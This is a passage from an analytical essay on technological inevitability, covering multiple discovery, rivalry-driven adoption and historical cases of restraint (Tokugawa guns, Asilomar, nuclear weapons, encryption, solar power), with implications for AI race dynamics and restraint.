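| 2% | 90% | 67% |
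| 3% | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% | almost 0% |

If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 2 to 3% a year, a discovery that one researcher abandons will more likely than not remain unmade for two decades. If a project takes two years instead of one, the same risk of being beaten is spread over a longer period, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years rises to between 74% and 82%.

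The 2 to 3% may understate the annual risk, though. Hill and Stein's 3% is the risk of losing during the few months between submission and publication, whereas Clancy's calculation treats a similar figure as the risk over a year. If the gap is four months, a 3% risk is nearly 9% a year, and the chance that nobody else solves the protein in 20 years falls to about 16%. That 16% is probably too low for science in general, because structural biologists choose from a catalogue of known proteins and mostly use the same technique, so two teams can easily choose the same problem. The risk may also be concentrated in short periods, for example if a new instrument suddenly makes a protein solvable for every team. Still, the difference in time periods makes Clancy's figure for the average discovery seem less certain than the agreement between the surveys suggests.

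Clancy names two weaknesses in his calculation. The chance of rediscovery may change over time, rising as related knowledge accumulates or falling as researchers turn to other questions. The calculation also treats all ideas alike, although more people look for the ones that seem important.

Good evidence supports the second point. The most popular group of similar proteins in the data bank has almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers collected 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hill and Stein also find in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors.

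So Clancy tries a 10% yearly chance that someone comes up with an important idea, which leaves only a 12% chance that nobody does in 20 years. He offers the 10% as an illustration, and it is hard to check whether the chance rises that much for important ideas. According to a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell, proteins at the 90th percentile of potential get 30% more submissions than those at the 10th, whereas raising the yearly chance from 2.5% to 10% is a fourfold increase. A few extremely attractive problems may draw that much extra competition, but problems that are merely promising probably don't.

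Clancy concludes that the central discoveries in human knowledge would likely have been made even without the people who made them, but that more peripheral ones could easily have been missed. Discoveries that turn out to matter a lot but didn't look important beforehand are the most likely to be missed, because few people are trying to make them.

### When rivals stop reading each other's work

Most discoveries become public, and then nobody has much reason to make them again. War and political division sometimes keep news from passing between two communities, which lets researchers see whether both make the same discoveries.

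During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists' citations of enemy papers fell by 85% relative to the share of such papers before the war. Clancy describes how Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the titles of scientific papers into English and measured how similar each title was to the five closest titles from each side. Before 1914, American titles were about as similar to the closest titles from Germany and its allies as to the closest American ones. A gap then opened and widened every year until the end of the war. After that it stopped growing, but it didn't fully close.

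If existing knowledge had determined what scientists would discover next, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things. The divergence in titles is evidence that circumstances can redirect science quickly. It is weaker evidence that one side would have missed what the other found, since two communities may study different things because their needs differ. A country under blockade, for example, has good reasons to research substitutes for whatever it can't import.

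The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow from the 1930s, and how his student Vladimir Arnold solved one of David Hilbert's famous problems and opened a new field of geometry. American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that a problem had stumped him for 20 years and he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

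These stories fit a low rate of rediscovery. But if most Soviet discoveries had been unknown in America, their sudden arrival after 1991 should have transformed American mathematics. American mathematicians started citing Soviet papers much more, yet Borjas and Doran found little change in the total number of papers or in how often people cited them. Either the most important ideas had crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or Americans had found them independently. Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the country and checking how many have an American counterpart. That would test inevitability much better than another list of multiples.

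### What this implies for AI

None of these studies covers AI, so anyone who applies them to AI has to guess the rate of independent invention. The average rate is surely far too low for AGI. Clancy's rule is that an idea has backup discoverers when people can see in advance that it will be important, and several rich companies are already trying to build AGI with similar methods. If one of them gave up, the chance that another reached the same capability within a year might be 50% or more.

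Yet that figure describes what happens when one competitor leaves and the others carry on. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance per year of reaching some capability. The chance that at least one reaches it within a year is 67%. If one laboratory stops, the chance is still 59%, and the average wait rises from about 1.5 years to 1.7. If four stop, the chance falls to 20% and the average wait is five years. Real laboratories are not independent, because they hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, so one laboratory's departure might delay the capability a little more than this. Statistics on rediscovery are a good reason to expect little delay from one company's restraint, but not from an agreement that binds all the companies.

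The same reasoning applies to safety. Perhaps only a handful of people are looking for a method to detect whether an AI system is hiding its faults. If so, the method is one of Clancy's twigs, and it might not appear for a long time if those people worked on something else. This evidence makes differential technological development look more promising than Dafoe's doubts suggest, because extra effort makes the most difference where the fewest people are doing the same work. But his worry about foresight remains, since neglected ideas are by definition the ones that most people didn't recognise.

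Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a similar view of technology in general. He expects major paradigms to show up eventually, but thinks people can greatly influence their timing, sequence and details. Existing technologies can be combined in far more ways than anyone could try, and whichever option gets an early lead tends to attract the money and attention that keep it ahead. In favor of inevitability, he argues that only a small share of those combinations may be useful, and that inventors can survey the possibilities in a way that biological evolution cannot. He roughly agrees with Barnett and colleagues about which major technologies will arrive, but not about the order.

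### The objection from shared background

Even a very high rate of multiple discovery wouldn't prove that a discovery was bound to happen. Scientists who work separately have usually read the same textbooks, learnt the same methods and bought the same instruments. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), an essay in a science newsletter, argues that they make the same discoveries because they are following the same path out of many possible ones. Another path might have led to an equally successful physics without quarks, or biology without genes.

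The essay draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that scientists adjust their theories, instruments and ways of processing data until they fit together. Researchers who then use them will keep getting the same results. But a science with a different starting point could have ended up with a different set that also fit together.

This is a serious objection to the claim that history would produce the same technologies from any starting point. It gives much less support to someone who hopes to steer AI now, because today's laboratories share a background and will continue to. Given what everyone in the field already knows, a high rate of independent invention means that one person's refusal to develop a technology changes little.

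The objection also applies better to theories than to machines. Two incompatible theories might both account for the measurements that scientists choose to make, but a telephone works only if it carries a voice. But Hacking thought that even technologies work partly because people rebuild parts of the world to resemble the laboratory. *Measure for Measure* doesn't fully accept this, and it's hard to see how his view would explain irrigation. The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish has its faults, but unlike the one between Newton and Leibniz, it avoids this objection because the two societies had no textbooks in common.

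### Do countries adopt faster when power is dispersed?

Multiple discovery concerns whether someone will invent a technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) use about two centuries of data to test a separate claim, that rivalry makes others adopt the technology. They start from the observation that new technologies nearly always hurt some people, who lobby governments to block them. A threat from abroad gives a government a reason to overrule the lobbies.

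In their model, a government chooses a level of support *s* for a new technology. Firms (which stand for whoever would lose from the technology) oppose it, and consumers want it. The government ends up choosing the *s* that makes

3*V*(*s*) + *g*_f(*s*) + *g*_c(*s*)

as large as possible. Here *g*_f and *g*_c are the direct effects on firms and consumers, and *V* is the expected result of disputes with other countries. *V* counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. A little extra strength is most likely to change the result of a dispute when the two sides are closely matched. When power is spread more evenly, therefore, *V* rises faster with *s*, and the government supports the technology more.

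To measure how evenly power is spread, Milner and Solstad take each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If state *i* has share π_i and there are *n* states, the concentration of power is

√[(Σπ_i² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

This measure is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. If one of four states has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is 0.6. The real figure has stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

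They compare this with the growth in use per person of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They stop counting a technology once it becomes outdated, so a country that sends fewer telegrams because it has telephones isn't counted as falling behind. The main regression has 82,567 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year.

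When concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, adoption speeds up from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Over 20 years, use of a technology per person would roughly triple instead of reaching about 2.3 times its starting level. The estimated effect is larger than that of a comparable change in democracy, civil war or interstate war. A similar rise in concentration would slow adoption to about 2.9% a year on the same estimate, so technologies still spread when rivalry eases, but more slowly. Milner and Solstad also found no link between concentration and how quickly people invented the 20 technologies.

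Their sample can't show whether competition makes refusal impossible, because they chose these technologies partly for being widely used in many countries. That leaves out anything that countries successfully refused. Ogburn and Thomas's list has a similar gap.

### How much of this is cause and effect?

Concentration has only one value per year for the whole world, so the 82,567 observations contain just 188 yearly values of it, and neighbouring years are much alike. Milner and Solstad's standard errors allow for similarity within each country's history of a given technology, but not for whatever affects all countries in the same year, so the main result looks more precise than it is.

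They also run the test with a single world average for each year, which gives a fairer sample size. The relationship holds, and concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the world's pace of adoption. But the estimated effect shrinks by more than a third when they control for the average level of democracy. Trade, schooling, the cost of shipping and many other things also changed over those two centuries, and any of them could account for part of the remaining effect.

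Milner and Solstad also test which change comes first. One variable "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other that already use the other's own past. They find that concentration helps to predict later adoption, but not the reverse. In the abstract of *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) they call this "a temporally causal effect", which is a bit strong. A falling barometer helps to predict rain without causing it, and they acknowledge in the text that the test can't establish causation.

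Some of their other checks are more persuasive. The effect gets slightly larger when they leave out iron production and energy use, which might themselves be signs of technology, from the measure of power. It also grows by about 20% when they drop televisions and cash machines, the two technologies least useful in a conflict. The theory predicts this increase, but both technologies spread only after 1945, so dropping them also changes the mix of periods.

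One result fits poorly with military-economic selection. Dafoe's theory implies that a threat matters most when the rival can reach the country it threatens. Yet increases in military spending by neighbours and great powers have a much smaller association with adoption than the worldwide distribution of power does. Milner and Solstad wanted to explain worldwide waves of adoption, and the worldwide distribution of power may be the right measure for that. It is less clear why a government would respond more to that distribution than to military buildups by its neighbours. Part of the reason may be that the distribution of power shifts at the same time as other worldwide changes that the regression leaves out.

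Sweden's railways show how the mechanism could work in practice. For more than a quarter of a century, the Swedish parliament rejected state funding for railways. Private attempts failed in the 1840s, big landowners were hostile, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the parliamentary session that began the following month soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Their military value was already well known, so a new sense of danger explains the timing better than a new discovery about trains. By the early 1870s, the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

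Milner and Solstad picked this case to illustrate their theory, so we can't infer from it how often governments behave this way. The case also gives some support to the other side, because Sweden went without a railway network for decades after the technology became available and still kept its independence. It missed out on much cheaper freight in that time, but it caught up once it decided to.

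### Military technology before industry

Rivalry should matter most in military technology. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) trace this technology through nearly 10,000 years in *Rise of the war machines*, using the Seshat historical databank. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies in 35 regions had, and combined the results into a score for metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. They then tested what predicts a region's score a century later.

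One theory they tested has nothing to do with war. The economist Michael Kremer argued that more people means more potential inventors, and that each invention makes further ones possible. If *T* is the level of technology and *N* is the world's population, this gives

d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*,

where *k* is a constant, so doubling either population or existing technology doubles the speed of progress. Other theories stress contact between societies, or the pressure that iron weapons and mounted warriors put on everyone within their reach.

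The analysis found some support for all of these. The best predictor of a region's score was its score a century earlier. On a common scale, the effect of iron and cavalry was 0.047, that of world population 0.039, and that of being close to the Silk Routes, the trade network across Eurasia, 0.027. Speaking a language related to that of a well-armed society also helped (0.037), as did productive farmland, though less reliably (0.020). The full model accounts for 96% of the variation. Much of that is because scores change slowly, but the model still accounts for 72% when Turchin and colleagues remove the terms for a region's own past scores and its links to other regions' scores.

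Turchin and colleagues conclude that a society's weapons depended mainly on the networks of exchange and competition around it. They detected no effect from its size or administrative sophistication. Arabia, for instance, had no large states in the early first millennium AD, but it adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300, as trade drew it closer to the Roman and Persian empires.

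This is close to what Dafoe's theory predicts, and it counts against the idea that each society chose its weapons according to its own character. But the study has no direct measure of rivalry. Merchants on the Silk Routes carried news and goods, so a region near the routes could learn about a better bow without being threatened. Turchin and colleagues leave measuring warfare between societies to future work, and they treat their causal conclusions as provisional.

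The score is also the same whether a society invented a weapon, copied it, or had it brought by conquerors. The difference between copying and conquest matters little for military-economic selection, but it matters a great deal to the people concerned and to anyone asking whether they had a choice. There is only one observation per century, so a ruler could keep a weapon out for sixty years without the data showing it.

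## Historical cases of technologies refused, restricted or redirected

Milner and Solstad's data leave out every technology that countries refused, so evidence about refusal has to come from individual cases. These cases can be used to test Barnett and colleagues' rule that restraint fails when a technology gives its users a quick, large advantage that nothing else provides. A fair test requires the same information about every case: how large the advantage was, how soon it would have come, whether a substitute existed, whether anyone could detect cheating, how long restraint lasted, and what ended it.

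### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe looked for a society that had resisted the pressure of military competition, and settled on Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. He told 80,000 Hours that Japan began this period with guns and cannon and then "uninvented" them. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until nobody remembered how. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships to demand trade, and promised to return with more. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

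The best-known account of Japan's turn away from guns is *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Perrin dated the turn to 1637, and Kirkus Reviews called it "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

Japanese historians have rejected this account since the 1980s. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) describes their archival findings. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, peasants owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase of a third during years when, according to Perrin, the country was turning away from guns. In Matsumoto in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. After an uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back.

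Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, cites an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period. Farmers used them to keep boar and deer off their crops, while samurai turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own schools. Sakai's gunsmiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s, a generation after Perrin's date. Their output collapsed by about 1700, to either 500 or fewer than 50 (the article gives both figures). Galindo García also reports a fall at Nagahama, another centre, from 387 guns to 284, but the first total covers 49 years and the second covers nine, so these figures imply that yearly output rose.

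Dafoe is therefore right about the central control and the stipends, but wrong that Japan lost the technology. Japan only stopped improving its guns. The Japanese knew about flintlocks from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities while everyone kept using matchlocks.

Politics explains the Tokugawa shogunate's retreat from gun-making better than distaste for guns does. lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes Alexander Astroth's argument that once the regional lords could no longer get guns at home or abroad, the shogunate had no need to make any itself. The Tokugawa had defeated all their rivals and wanted to keep them weak, and the sea kept foreign armies away. Inspectors at 53 checkpoints on the roads to the capital searched travellers for weapons, so a lord would have struggled to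 rearm in secret, although many villagers hid unregistered guns.

The corrected story still supports Dafoe's theory, because Japan's military technology stagnated while nobody could threaten the government and advanced again as soon as somebody could. It is a weaker example of a people choosing a way of life, since one family imposed the restrictions after winning a civil war. A better supply of muskets wouldn't have closed the gap that Perry exposed, which was also in steamships, heavy guns and industry. India had never stopped making guns, and Britain still conquered it. Japan's late start led to treaties that let foreign powers limit its tariffs, but it kept its independence and defeated Russia in 1905.

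### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learnt to splice DNA from one species into another. One planned experiment would have put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

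The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. For some work, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to put off a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded, and it began to relax them a few years later as the feared hazards failed to appear.

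Biologists gave up little by holding back. Researchers made human insulin in modified bacteria in 1978, and it went on sale in 1982. The rules were meant to set the conditions for introducing the technology, not to prevent it. Biologists also had little reason to cheat, because they would normally want to publish their results, which would reveal that they had broken the rules.

Rivalry still put pressure on the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing other laboratories to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the breach did no known harm. But even a community of a few hundred people who knew each other had at least one breach within a year of adopting binding rules.

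In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts treats the moratorium as one of many precedents. She suggests that AI researchers could similarly agree in advance on what to do in well-defined situations, including when to stop a line of research. Asilomar is a good precedent for such an agreement, but not for a permanent ban.

### Cloning and heritable gene editing

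Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person.

The temptation to clone people was never strong. Dolly the sheep was the one success from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a failure rate like that in people would have been horrific. Would-be parents also have other ways to have children. Barnett and colleagues point out that any benefit to a country would be slow to arrive. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, without any explicit agreement between them, although it would make them more competitive. That advantage is still speculative, because nobody knows how to edit in the qualities a government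 would want.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He wanted to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection safely by washing the sperm. A Chinese court found that He had forged ethical approval documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison.

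He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment shows that a norm among scientists will not stop every scientist. A small team did it in secret, and the world learnt of it only after the twins were born. But if military-economic selection were at work here, we would expect other countries to have hurried to match him. They condemned him instead, and China tightened its law. The norm now faces a commercial test from Preventive, an American start-up that announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe.

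### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. The United States and its main rivals built atomic and hydrogen bombs as fast as they could, but most other countries that could have built them did not.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on the legal-scholarship site Verfassungsblog, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or pursued, and notes that they abandoned most of them. If that count includes today's nine nuclear states, about a quarter of the programmes led to an arsenal that still exists. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

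Far more countries have gone without nuclear weapons than have built them, although Barnett and colleagues count the weapons as a failure of restraint because many countries did. West Germany and Japan relied on American weapons for protection instead of building their own. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which also depended on it, to drop their programmes. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty gave states some assurance that their neighbours weren't building nuclear weapons, with inspections to check.

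Inspectors have a reasonable chance of catching a cheat, because making bomb fuel takes large, unusual plants. They don't always manage it. Iraq had a secret programme that they discovered only after its defeat in 1991. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Restraint can also be costly. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory by 1996 in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. (Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so it's hard to say what keeping them would have done.)

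Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that might fight a nuclear war, while 25 would form 300. This is a crude measure of danger, since most pairs have no quarrel, but it shows how much there was to gain from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though nobody could prevent their invention.

### Nuclear power in the United States

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, who found that safety oversight had made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Costs had been following the usual pattern, falling by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer designs. Engineers therefore learnt less about how to build them cheaply and safely, and high costs put buyers off.

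Regulation probably wasn't the only cause of the decline in American nuclear power. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose, which makes any project that takes a decade to build more expensive. Construction declined more than use did, and reactors still supply a little under a fifth of American electricity.

Estimates of the loss from resistance to nuclear power vary. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates it at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, plus thousands of lives, mostly because the alternatives pollute the air more. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a table of cases also from AI Impacts, gives a range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and 1,000 to 10,000 lives. The table dates the resistance from 1964, when a utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay in California, and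 lists Italy's 1987 referendum and Germany's 2011 decision to close its reactors.

Barnett and colleagues attribute all this to the availability of coal, oil and gas, and their explanation holds up well. France did the opposite and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, but this never gave it an advantage that forced Italy or Germany to follow. Thousands of deaths from air pollution are a terrible harm, but they don't help foreign rivals much, so competition did little to correct the choice.

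People can also see whether anyone is building a reactor, whereas a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. The harm from nuclear power also grows roughly with the number of plants, so even a partial ban reduces it. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, the degree of restraint achieved with nuclear power would not be enough.

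### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The US government had long treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In the early 1990s, encryption, previously used mainly by spies and banks, became software that anyone could run. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority unscramble them, but the plan had failed by 1996.

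The export rules on encryption lasted a little longer. Products for foreign customers could generally use only 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In January 1997 a graduate student in California found such a key in three and a half hours. 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possibilities, were already in use inside the United States. The government lifted most of the limits in January 2000.

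Barnett and colleagues describe this as a collapse within five years. That is true of Clipper, but the export controls went back decades and worked fairly well while encryption was built into hardware. They also mention the prosecution of developers. Officials investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years but never charged him.

Even so, this is the clearest case in favour of their rule. Online shops needed encryption immediately and had no substitute for it. Foreign programmers could write it themselves from published mathematics, and nobody could stop people copying software. In their other examples, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the licensing of printing presses by Catholic monarchs, a government also tried to withhold something that people elsewhere already wanted and could copy. None of these examples involved rivals agreeing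 not to build something.

The failed controls still affected how encryption was built. To sell abroad, American companies built the weak keys into their products, and other programmers wrote software to work with them. In 2015, 15 years after the rule ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using weak 1990s encryption.

### Solar power

Governments steered solar power by paying for it. American engineers built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and for years such cells were used mainly on satellites, where price hardly mattered. The cost of a panel fell from around $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, to less than 50 cents by 2020.

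The cost of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. If production so far has grown *x*-fold and the starting cost was *C*₀, the cost is now

*C* = *C*₀ · *x*^(−0.32),

because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. The total had grown roughly a millionfold by 2020, which takes $100 down to about $1.20. Actual prices fell even further.

Early doublings of solar capacity cost the least. At $100 per watt, going from one megawatt to two costs about $100 million. Going from 100 gigawatts to 200 costs about $250 billion, even though panels are much cheaper by then. Each doubling cuts the price by a fifth, so early buyers have far more influence per dollar.

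After the 1973 oil crisis, the American and Japanese governments funded solar research and bought solar panels that were not commercially viable, and in 1994 Japan began to subsidise panels on household roofs. A German law of 2000 guaranteed a high fixed price for 20 years to anyone who fed solar power into the grid, and passed the cost on to electricity customers. Chinese manufacturers, with help from state banks and local governments, built enormous factories to meet the demand. New solar farms can now produce electricity more cheaply than new coal plants in much of the world.

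It is hard to say how much sooner this happened because of the subsidies. Cheaper panels also sell better, so sales and price affect each other, and the computer industry was improving silicon anyway. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested, as a moderate position, that an early push for electric cars might have brought them forward by five or ten years. A similar gain for solar power would be well worth having.

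Subsidy has a big practical advantage over restraint because it requires no agreement and no monitoring for cheating. German electricity customers paid for subsidies that made solar panels cheaper for everyone else. But subsidy does less than a ban would. Solar power has added to the world's energy supply more than it has replaced fossil fuels, and the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024.

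### The rule against the record

| Case | Advantage forgone | Substitute | Cheating visible? | Duration and ending | Mechanize rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better guns, Japan | Large in war, small in peace | None | Mostly | About 200 years; foreign warships | Fails as worded |
| Recombinant DNA | Months of research | Safer experiments | Usually | 7 months; graded rules | No test |
| Human cloning | Slight and slow | Other fertility treatment | Not reliably | Since 1997; still holds | Too recent |
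| Heritable gene editing | Slight so far | Embryo screening, sperm washing | Not reliably | One known breach, 2018 | Too recent |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, within years | Allies' weapons, for some | Often | Nine states; most others still hold back | Fits great powers only |
| US nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas | Yes | Since about 1970; partial | Fits |
| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | None | No | Clipper 3 years, export limits decades; software spread | Fits |
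| Solar power | None (a subsidy) | Fossil fuels | Not needed | Subsidies from the 1970s | No test |

The rule fits encryption and nuclear power best. It fits worst with Japan, which left a quick and irreplaceable military advantage unused for two centuries, and with the many states that could have built nuclear weapons and haven't. Both exceptions are consistent with Dafoe's theory, because Japan had no rival within reach and many of the non-nuclear states had a protector. A much better rule would be that restraint fails among rivals who can reach each other and have no other way to be safe. That would give people who want restraint something to work on, because governments can create alliances and inspections.

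Barnett and colleagues could reply that they are talking about humanity as a whole. Somebody built the bomb, so humanity failed to forgo it, however many countries stayed out. That is a fair reading of their essay, and it lets the rule survive every case in the table except Japan, which arguably doesn't count either because the better guns existed elsewhere all along. However, a rule about humanity as a whole can't be used to advise any particular country. Sweden gave up its plans for a nuclear weapon although others had one, and it seems to have chosen well.

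The other cases AI Impacts has investigated look at first like stronger counterexamples. One is reflecting a little sunlight away from the Earth, which could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, and would cost perhaps a thousandth of that. It would work within months or years, but nobody has done it, and for decades climate scientists hardly studied it. The editor of a major climate journal broke that taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A small scientific community evidently has a lot of control over a technology while it exists mainly on paper.

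In the other case, researchers could have tested covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics boards don't readily approve such trials. AI Impacts attributes this partly to how people assign blame, since a board is in trouble if it approves a trial that goes wrong but isn't blamed for deaths that a trial would have prevented.

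These are large advantages to the world, but it isn't clear that anyone who could have acted would have gained much. Demand for vaccines was so high that Pfizer would have sold as many two months later. AI Impacts itself considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to temptation. The cases are good evidence that enormous benefits go unclaimed, but much weaker evidence that a company will forgo large profits. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep a good share of the value they create.

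### How people choose the cases

Barnett and colleagues mostly pick restraints that failed, while AI Impacts looks for ones that worked. AI Impacts says its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds cases by brainstorming, asking around and choosing a promising example. The project has investigated three cases and lists over a dozen more that it hasn't, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Because both largely select cases by outcome, neither collection can be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds, just as a list of multiple discoveries can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

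Grace's list is longer, with looser criteria. It includes the American regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year. It also includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, though she remarks that maybe these just aren't useful. The same doubt applies to many cases of apparent restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft, which are in Maas's collection, were dangerous, but also expensive and not much better than ordinary aircraft.

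Errors also spread between collections. Maas cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but the records from Kumamoto and Matsumoto contradict this. He also says electric cars lost their share of the American market in the early 1900s because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Some drivers may have, but the batteries of the time were poor, and a determinist would point to them first to explain the decline.

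Maas makes a good argument in the Verfassungsblog essay that the bias also runs the other way, leading historians to undercount restraint. Weapons that were built are hard to forget, while cancelled plans get little attention, if their records survive at all. Historians may also assume that a state abandoned a project because it would never have worked, when officials were worried about the risks. If people developed 90 out of 100 tempting technologies and refused ten, and historians knew about 90% of the developed ones but only 30% of the refused ones, they would count 81 developed and three refused. They would conclude that restraint happens less than 4% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

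Valuable technologies can be delayed even when nobody is deliberately holding them back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. She also suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure as infinitely strong and any temporary delay as no delay at all. The penicillin case supports her first point, but no rivals were racing to develop the drug, so it provides little evidence about what happens when competitors are involved.

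A better sample would start from forecasts. Researchers could take the technologies that experts in, say, 1960 expected within 30 years, ask judges who don't know the outcomes to rate the advantage of each, and then count how many arrived. Kennedy's warning is such a forecast, and it was too high by at least six countries. But he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time and had good reason to choose a frightening number.

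## Historical cases of rivals misjudged in arms races

Kennedy's warning was about how many countries would want the bomb. Governments have also badly misjudged how fast a single rival was moving. Those mistakes matter more for the advice to keep pace, because a country can't match a rival's pace without knowing what it is.

### The German bomb

The United States started building the atomic bomb mainly because it feared that Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Arthur Compton ran the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb programme, which became the Manhattan Project. In June 1942 he warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did.

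They knew a lot of it, but drew the opposite conclusion. That same month, German leaders decided against a full-scale effort. According to Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?*, they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms factories needed the materials and workers. They also doubted that anyone else would succeed in time, so they underestimated the Americans, who had overestimated them. Germany escaped the consequences only because it surrendered about ten weeks before the first American test.

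By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while it might still be wrong. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, captured German research papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later called the papers irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. He was less certain at the time, and Groves was satisfied only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their uranium.

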